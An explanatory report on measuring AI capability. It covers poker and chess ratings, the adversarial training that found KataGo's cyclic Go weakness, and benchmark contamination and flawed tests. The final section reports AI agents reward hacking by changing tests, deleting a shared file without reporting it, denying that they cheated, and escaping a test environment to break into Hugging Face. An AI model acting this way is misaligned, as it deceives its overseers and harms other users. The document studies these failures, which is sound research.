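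The AIVAT correction made it possible to assess DeepStack's results against individual opponents. By chip count, DeepStack lost to Dmitry Lesnoy by 87 thousandths per hand, with a margin of error of 753. AIVAT put it ahead by 411, plus or minus 138. In a separate series of 28 matches, each played until one player ran out of chips, DeepStack and its opponents won 14 each. The uncorrected estimate of DeepStack's chance of winning a match was 50%, plus or minus 20 points, while AIVAT gave 59%, plus or minus 1.8.

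Even a precise estimate measures performance only against the opponents played. Brown and Sandholm, whose Libratus was DeepStack's rival, point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs. Libratus had beaten specialists and the previous leading program, Baby Tartanian8. AIVAT does not resolve this objection, because it corrects for luck in the cards and not for the choice of opponents.

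### Choosing the value function in advance

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the value function does not depend on the results it will correct. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show what can happen when it does. They adjusted the value function to minimize the spread of the results from 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played in six-player games against five professionals. Every player then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because in poker one player's gain is another's loss.

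They then adjusted the function separately for each player, first to make that player look like a winner and then like a loser. For every player, they could "prove" both conclusions from the same hands, with p-values below 10^-60. An evaluator who tried several value functions and published the most flattering result would be doing a milder version of the same thing. Kim and Sandholm therefore advise fixing the function before seeing the data.

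The advice matters for Pluribus because the claim that it was superhuman depends on the AIVAT correction. By chip count, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. Its developers published the AIVAT estimate, which was a gain of 48 with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm say that the original analysis was correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke the rule. Sandholm was one of Pluribus's developers.

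Their second contribution is to give less weight to hands for which the value function's estimates are uncertain. This reduced the standard error from 99 to 75, so the same precision takes 43% fewer hands, at the risk of some bias. But the original standard error of 99 was higher than the 88 from simply counting chips, because they had trained the value function on little data and did not know Pluribus's strategy. Compared with counting chips, the weighted method needs about 27% fewer hands.

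### Chess engine rating lists

Programs can easily play each other thousands of times, which makes it possible to detect differences too small to show up in the number of games a human could play. *Useful data*, a page from the wiki of the chess program Stockfish, describes a test of whether a database of solved endings makes the program stronger. Over 25,892 games, the version with the database won 4,084, lost 3,298 and drew 18,510, an improvement of 10.55 Elo points with a margin of error of 2.25.

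Enthusiasts use such games to rank chess programs, which they call engines. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, has published a list since the 1980s. The SSDF says its members also arranged several hundred games between programs and people in serious tournaments, and used the results to align the list's ratings with human ratings. The early level was too high. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the association lowered it by 49 points and then another 23 in 1985, and by about 20 more in 1986.

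*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers, but the differences between neighbours on the list are still uncertain. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), Stockfish 15 has a rating of 3574 after 480 games, 17 points above Stockfish 14 and level with Stockfish 13. If draws were as common as in Stockfish's own test, the margin of error after 480 games is about 17 points on Stockfish 15's rating alone.

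Ratings also depend on the conditions of play. CCRL, another engine-testing group, keeps separate lists for slower and faster games and adjusts the time limits to a standard processor, as Banks (2025) describes in *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)*. A lead can also be statistically significant without being large. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. An equal player would almost never win all 28 decisive games, but the score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points.

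### AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, against other programs. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, under the same time limits as the Seoul match. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, the version that had won 60 games against professionals. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and Master at 4,858.

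The researchers included AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to connect these ratings with human ones. Without those games, they write, AlphaGo's ratings would have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

AlphaGo Zero's clear win over Master is good evidence that it was stronger than professionals, but the size of its lead is much less certain. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post, puts its rating more than 1,500 points above the best human's. At that gap, the human should win about one game in 5,600, which is too rare for anyone to check by playing. Even a 100–0 score would only show that the lead was probably at least 600 points or so. A program with a 600-point lead would win about 97% of its games, and it would win 100 in a row about one time in 20.

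The choice of human reference can also change a rating by hundreds of points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the rating one version of AlphaZero would have on the GoRatings list of professionals. Three ways of linking it to human players gave 3813, 3419 and 3174. The highest estimate is close to the 3845 rating of the world's top player at the time, and the lowest is close to the rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

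### Why self-play can exaggerate gains

A program that trains against its predecessor may learn to exploit a weakness that other opponents do not have. Its results then improve much more against the predecessor than against other opponents.

Selection adds to the problem. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games, a margin equivalent to 35 Elo points. A network that was no better than its predecessor would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time, and would then seem to have gained at least 35 points. Adding up the margins of the networks that passed would count the lucky results and leave out the unlucky ones.

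Silver and colleagues used a tournament for the final ratings, but the developers of Leela Zero, another self-taught Go program, rated each new network by its games against the previous one. *SAI* (2019), which describes a related program, reports that such ratings are believed to be inflated. To correct this, the paper matched each network against several others of similar strength, with about 13,000 pairings among 1,000 networks.

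Handicaps raise the same difficulty. DeepMind found that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol could give the version that beat Fan Hui three extra stones at the start, and that Master was another three stones stronger. But David Silver, the project's lead researcher, warned that these figures might not apply to handicaps against people, as Okun reported from a Go summit in China in May 2017. Professionals suggested that one reason was AlphaGo's tendency to play slowly when ahead, so a version that started with three extra stones might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up.

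Tests against programs can favour a change that would be harmful against people. Brown and Sandholm tried removing actions that an early form of Libratus chose only rarely. Against Baby Tartanian8, it went from losing 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand to winning 18, though the margins of error overlap. The change also made its play more predictable. A professional could have taken advantage of this, but Baby Tartanian8 did not adapt to its opponents. The full version of Libratus did not use the change in the last two betting rounds.

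### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

An Elo rating places every player on a single scale, so if A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, then A is likely to beat C. Rock, paper and scissors break this rule. All three would receive the same rating, so Elo would predict an equal contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from Go with the program Zen and two reduced versions of AlphaGo, one with only the value network and the other with only the policy network.

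| First player | Second player | First player's actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo | Policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo | Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen | Value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues propose giving each player extra numbers that describe its style as well as its strength. With two such numbers per player, their system picked all three favourites correctly.

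Cycles also make rankings depend on who takes part. If these three programs play each other equally often, the policy-network version comes first with an average score of 65%, ahead of the value-network version with 55%. If two more copies of the value-network version join, that version moves into first place with 52.5% and the policy-network version falls to 47.5%, although no program has changed. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises against comparing Elo ratings from different papers unless the tournaments were identical.

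Ratings can still be useful when such cycles occur. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that cycles exist in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, but that a simple ordering still holds for many players. *JiangJun* (2023) examined successive versions of a program for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found that cycles were most pronounced at middle ratings and faded towards the top and bottom. This gives some reason to trust the ratings of the strongest programs, but only against opponents like those in the test. A pool of programs trained in similar ways may not include any that play in a style that would beat the strongest ones, and people have since found styles that beat the best Go programs.

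## Can a program that beats champions still have weaknesses people can exploit?

The best Go programs would beat any professional in an ordinary game, yet a researcher who had learned one particular trick won 14 of 15 games against such a program. Both can be true because a program's average strength differs from its worst-case strength. Average strength is its expected score against a typical mix of opponents, which ratings and most matches estimate. Worst-case strength is its expected score against the opponent that does best against it.

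Suppose a program scores 99% against 999 opponents and 5% against one other. If it plays them all equally often, its average is 98.9%, but its worst case is 5%. A more extreme case is a rock, paper, scissors player who always chooses rock. This player scores 50% against people who choose at random, counting a tie as half a win. An adaptive opponent, who studies a player's habits and adjusts to exploit them, will soon choose paper every time and win every round.

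Game theorists call this weakness exploitability and measure it as how much more the best possible counter-strategy wins against the program than it would against perfect play. Nobody can calculate that for a game as large as Go, but any successful attack sets a minimum. If an opponent wins 97% of its games in a contest where perfect play would guarantee either side 50%, the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might work.

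### Levy's "do-nothing" chess

The chess master David Levy exploited weaknesses in chess programs in the 1970s. In 1968 he bet John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that no program would beat him within ten years. He describes his method in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Programs of the time could calculate only a short way ahead, so after checking that the program had no immediate tactical trick, he made moves that looked pointless but would matter much later than it could search.

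Levy settled the bet in 1978 with a match against the program Chess 4.7. In the first game he overdid his strategy and nearly lost, but he managed a draw and then won the next two. He tried sharp, tactical chess in the fourth game and lost, then returned to his strategy and won the fifth. That gave him 3.5 points from four games with the strategy and none from the one game without it. This suggests the strategy helped, but one game is very little evidence, and Levy thought he was at least 200 rating points stronger than the program anyway.

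In 1984, International Master David Levy played Cray Blitz, the world computer chess champion. Levy (1984) wrote in *The intelligent gamer* that the program had beaten players rated over 2300 in tournament games, when a US master's rating began at 2200. He prepared by practising with another International Master, Danny Kopec, and won 4–0.

That score exaggerates how badly Cray Blitz played. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4*, the program lost the second and third games because of hardware failures. Its team also had to relay moves between London and a computer in Minnesota, which used up about a minute per move and caused errors. But Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote the program, doubted that it could have won even without these problems, according to LLNL, the US laboratory where his colleague Harry Nelson worked.

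*Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) quotes the AI researcher Donald Michie, who thought that Levy's style worked well against computers but not against human masters. Michie also described an informal test against Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. Dominic Lawson, a former county player with an estimated rating of about 2250, played it after about an hour's briefing from Levy. Deep Thought had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen about a month earlier, but Lawson put it in serious trouble before running short of time and losing. Lawson was much weaker than the players Deep Thought could beat, so his game is better evidence than Levy's own wins that the method itself was effective.

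Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the chess computers Deep Thought and Deep Blue, called Deep Thought a "tournament GM" (grandmaster) but "not a match GM". Tournament opponents usually play the program only once, while a match opponent studies each game before playing the next. Hsu concluded in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that a machine should have very few weaknesses, all of them hard to exploit. He designed Deep Blue's chips to recognise every known weakness of chess computers, and left a way to connect extra hardware if new weaknesses appeared.

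Levy's method stopped working before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. At the end of 1989, Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0, as he had predicted. He reached a very good position in the first game but still lost, because the program could now calculate too far ahead. People could reasonably hope that other weaknesses would also disappear as programs improved.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

In Go, a program that could beat champions still had weaknesses people could exploit. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero had. An idealised form of this training leads, in theory, to play that nobody can exploit, but a real program trains mostly on the kinds of position that it and its earlier versions create.

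A team from the research organisation FAR AI, MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions tested KataGo by training a second program to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the procedure:

1. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn from its losses. The second program, called the adversary, could ask KataGo's neural network to assess any position but could not see the numbers inside it.
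2. The adversary started with a randomly initialised network and played many games against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not to copy it.
3. When planning a move, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An ordinary self-taught program assumes that its opponent thinks as it does.
4. The adversary began with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, the researchers gave it a later version or let KataGo search more positions before moving.

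The first successful adversary exploited the rules for ending and scoring a game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed too early, apparently because it counted areas that still contained enemy stones as its own. It then lost under the scoring rules for computer Go, which it had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but these wins were little evidence of skill at Go. The researchers therefore prevented KataGo from passing early, and the same adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

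The researchers then repeated the training against the corrected version of KataGo and found a much more serious attack. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

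### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed to get KataGo to surround it with a large ring of connected stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, while keeping enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

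In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary set up its small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might find. In games like this, its estimate was usually above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost and returned to its last chance to win each one, but it chose a losing move every time, even after searching a billion positions.

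The adversary was otherwise a poor player. It lost to an author who was a Go novice, and it reached only a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server. Yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals, who would easily beat the adversary. Similar cycles distort ratings based on games between programs, but this one includes a player of beginner strength.

### A person learns the attack

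Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independently run version of KataGo and the strongest bot available there at the time. A player as strong as the bot would win 14 or more of 15 games about once in 2,000 attempts.

Pelrine also won when he gave the bot a head start of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a professional would almost never lose to anyone, human or computer. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, long the top-ranked professional, beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026 when he took a two-stone head start, apparently without using such an attack. Pelrine's attack more than made up for KataGo being far stronger than him in ordinary play.

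The cyclic attack also worked on other programs. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had learned to predict KataGo's replies, while Pelrine understood the general idea and could adjust it to a different opponent.

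### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

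In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. KataGo's December 2023 network had more than twice as much of this special training, but a new cyclic attack still won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that the attack's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536. The developers added examples of this attack to the training, but the researchers found another attack that beat the May 2024 network.

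For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had already faced, but the next one could still beat it. For the third defence, they trained a Go program that used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, while a vision transformer can compare distant points directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness.

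| Version attacked | Positions searched per move | Win rate of the cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows show that every defended program lost often to an attack designed for it. They do not rank the defences, because the researchers trained a different adversary in most cases and spent different amounts of computing on each. Not all the attacks were cyclic. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, but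 worked less well when KataGo searched more.

A more recent design mixes the two kinds of network. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that it cut the cyclic attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so the result shows better resistance to a known attack. It does not show how the improved network would fare against a new adversary trained to beat it, which is the test the earlier defences failed.

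### What people missed and what they added

Professionals and enthusiasts had practiced against KataGo and analyzed games with it for about three years without, as far as the researchers know, finding the cyclic weakness. People had noticed other faults in Go programs. Wang, one of the researchers, mentions a complicated opening sequence and the "ladder", a zigzag chase across the board, both of which developers have since dealt with. But rings are rare in normal games, and a strong player has little reason to spend over a hundred moves building a position that looks lost. The adversary was not limited to normal play and could play far more games than a person.

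Automated testing found this weakness, but a fixed benchmark would have included ring positions only if its author had already suspected a problem with them. The adversary, like Levy, changed its play according to what worked. People then explained the attack, showed that it worked against other programs and found further variations, some of which KataGo's developer added to the training.

### Public trials of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

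Developers can also look for weaknesses by letting the public play against their programs. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for four days. By the company's count, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and the program won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so some teams won more than once, either because they had found a tactic that worked or because they were better players. The games used only 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 playable characters, so the trial didn't test the program on the full game.

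Later that year, DeepMind entered AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in the game's public European rankings. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar reached the top league, Grandmaster, with each of the game's three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. The final version played about 30 games with each race, so it met far fewer opponents than OpenAI Five. DeepMind also hid AlphaStar's identity from opponents. This made the rating fairer because people played as they normally would, but it also kept them from studying the program and returning with a plan.

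Such trials expose a program to many more styles than a match with one champion does, but they can still miss a rare weakness. If ordinary players stumbled on a winning trick once in 100,000 games, a trial of 7,257 games would have only a 7% chance of including it. Those odds improve considerably when opponents can return, share what they learn and copy a successful team.

### Does it matter if nobody is trying to make the system fail?

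KataGo's vulnerability to cyclic attacks hardly matters for some purposes. Someone who uses the program to review their own games wants good advice about ordinary positions, and its average strength is a fair guide to the quality of that advice. A cyclic attack also takes deliberate effort over most of a game. It would be odd to call KataGo weak at Go because of this vulnerability.

The argument is less convincing when someone stands to gain from a failure. A fraudster can try many kinds of transaction against a detection system and repeat whichever gets through, much as the adversary did with KataGo. Rare failures can also add up without any attacker. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

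It is uncertain how far the result applies outside Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier cases to defend, because the programs are far better than people, the legal moves are limited and training already consists of playing against an opponent. Neither argument includes a failure rate for other systems. But KataGo shows that very strong average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance. Developers who need that guarantee have to search for weaknesses again after each fix, since KataGo's defences worked mainly against attacks it had already encountered.

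## What do fixed benchmarks measure well, and how do they wear out?

Fixed benchmarks are good for comparing systems because every system faces the same items. A developer can compare a new model with one that a rival tested last year, and anyone who has the items can repeat the test cheaply. An adaptive opponent is good at finding a system's weaknesses but poor at comparing systems, because each one faces a different attack.

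Benchmarks work best when the task is specific and the answer is easy to check. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), Angelina Wang, an information scientist at Cornell University, says that benchmarks test particular tasks and knowledge well, but not the underlying traits. A model that can solve a difficult differential equation might answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9.

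Benchmark results have also influenced the direction of AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. On a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and this result contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012 a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and most of the field turned to neural networks.

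### Why rankings last longer than scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He explains why in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test items private, because people who try many systems on the same items will end up choosing systems that suit those items by luck. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet. More than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a small set of images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. In theory, so much reuse should have made results on it worthless.

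The scores turned out to be unreliable. When researchers collected new test images by the original procedures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Rankings on ImageNet largely agree with those on CIFAR-10 and agree with those on many other datasets. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

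Suppose two models score 90% and 85% on a test, and then 78% and 71% on a new test with slightly harder images. Both original scores were too optimistic, but the first model is still better. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Rankings are enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, but not for a hospital that needs to know how often a model will be wrong.

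Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as dependable as those of the ImageNet era, when competitors trained on the same data. Language models train on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so a weaker model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This requires access to the models' training, which outsiders often lack.

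Language-model rankings also tend to combine many tasks, which can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. If the ranking uses average position, A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join. They finish last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average position is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B leads although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models in this way.

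### How much a small lead means

Even a perfectly sound benchmark is a sample of the questions its author could have asked. If a system gets 90% on 200 items, the standard error of that score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or about 2 points.

If a second system scores 92%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3 points, assuming the results are independent. Two equally good systems would then differ by at least 2 points about half the time. A 2-point lead would need about 1,700 items to be statistically significant at the usual level.

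Testing both systems on the same items usually helps, because the items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the systems disagree on 12 of 200 items and the leader gets eight of those 12 right. It then leads by four items, or 2 percentage points. Equally capable systems would split the 12 items at least that unevenly 39% of the time, so the lead is only weak evidence that the leader is better.

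### Saturation

As systems improve, a benchmark has more items that every system solves. These items add the same amount to every score, so they don't help show which system is better. When most items are like this, the benchmark is saturated.

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is an early example of a benchmark that wore out. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on it, and that researchers regard it as essentially solved. The test has 10,000 images, so such a method makes about 13 mistakes, and a few badly written digits can determine which system is ahead.

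Language benchmarks have saturated much faster. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that replaced the easier GLUE, lasted about 18 months before a system passed its human baseline. The turnover has continued in 2026. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an overall index, and version 5.0 of its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists many well-known tests as "legacy", including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and AIME 2025. The index now uses version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and version 2.1 is on the legacy list.

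Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while writing a meaningful benchmark for the best systems is not well understood. A saturated test can still be useful for checking whether a cheaper model meets an established standard or whether an update has broken anything.

### Contamination

A system can also score highly because its training data included the answers. Benchmark items often come from public websites, and developers train models on text from the same sites, so the items may end up in the training data by accident.

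SWE-bench Verified, until recently the most prominent test of AI programming, is a well-documented case of a benchmark wearing out. Its items come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a real bug or missing feature, along with the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, explains why it stopped reporting scores on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

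OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. One item required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's later release notes.

The company then had another model, GPT-5, question three models about the items. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to get a model to reveal what it knew, while a judge model graded how much new information appeared. A second check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models could reproduce details of some items:

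- Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem description and the exact fix when GPT-5 gave it only the item's identification number.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- GPT-5.2 described the correct fix from a short piece of the problem description.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the items, but not how much this raised their scores. A model may remember a fix it could have written anyway. OpenAI says it also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. The 31 suspicious items are 6.2% of the benchmark's 500, and the best published score had risen by almost the same amount over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination could therefore be large enough to affect comparisons of the best models, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of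 the 31 by a lucky guess.

An agent can also find the answer during the test. NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Removing the test items from the training data would not prevent it.

### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 95%. Systems that are right 90% and 80% of the time score about 85.5% and 76%, provided that their mistakes don't match the key's. A system that scores 99% must be reproducing many of the key's errors, which suggests that it had access to the key.

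In this example the errors lower the scores but leave the order unchanged. Hardt's group has studied how best to spend a labelling budget when labellers sometimes make mistakes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, collecting one label per item is best for ranking. The money saved by not checking each label can pay for more items, and random errors largely cancel out. But near the top of the scale, where the best systems may differ by only a point or two, a few wrong labels can decide the order.

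Test authors who look for difficult questions also tend to collect wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have the wrong answer in the key. To make the test hard, the author keeps only the questions that current models get wrong. If the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions may remain too, because a correct answer to them is marked wrong. If they do, the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

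Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written academic questions, used this kind of filter. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Artificial Analysis now classes the full exam as legacy and uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond in its index.

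### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified, like other programming benchmarks, uses a set of tests as its answer key. The model cannot see these tests. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others check that the fix has not broken anything else.

In a 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any problem they reported. In 59.4% of the items, they found serious flaws that made it very hard or impossible for a correct solution to be accepted.

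The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited items, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one item, the task was to change how a tool reads certain annotations in Python code. The tests used a function called "get_annotation", which the programmer who made the original fix had created. The problem description never mentioned this name, so a working solution that used a different name would fail.

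Another 18.8% had tests for things the description did not ask for. One came from a fix for three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited items, although The Decoder, a news site, reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 and every other item were sound, the maximum score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%. Contaminated models could exceed that maximum because they might have memorized the arbitrary name that a test required.

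SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove such flaws. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate items, and OpenAI kept 500. The second review found many more faults partly because it focused on items that a strong model failed. As models improve, they solve the sound items, so flawed ones make up a growing share of the items they still fail.

The Decoder also points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to drop the benchmark, since contaminated tests can make its rivals look better. But OpenAI published examples of the flaws, which anyone can check against the public items, and included its own model among the contaminated ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". The benchmark can also overstate ability, since code that passes every test may still not be good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

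### Agents that score without doing the task

Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing what the task's author wanted, for example by changing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. An agent that solves 60 out of 100 tasks and passes the checks on another 20 by reward hacking scores 80%, the same as an agent that solves 80.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates below for Claude, Grok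 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
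| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates cannot be used to correct a model's score on another benchmark, because the opportunities to cheat differ. But they vary enough that a comparison of two models is doubtful unless someone has checked how each got its score.

The amount of cheating also depends on the instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. Agents may even attack systems outside the test. InternetUA describes an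 incident in July 2026 in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Cheating is easy to miss if nobody looks beyond the score. In jumploops (2026), *Sol loves to cheat*, a programmer describes reaching 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then discovering that the model had started to cheat. NIST uses software to search the records of agents' runs. Its staff confirmed every successful cheat they reported, but they acknowledge that the software may have missed others. Efroni (2026), *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants opportunities to cheat in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts how often agents use the planted opportunities, but it doesn't detect cheating by other means.

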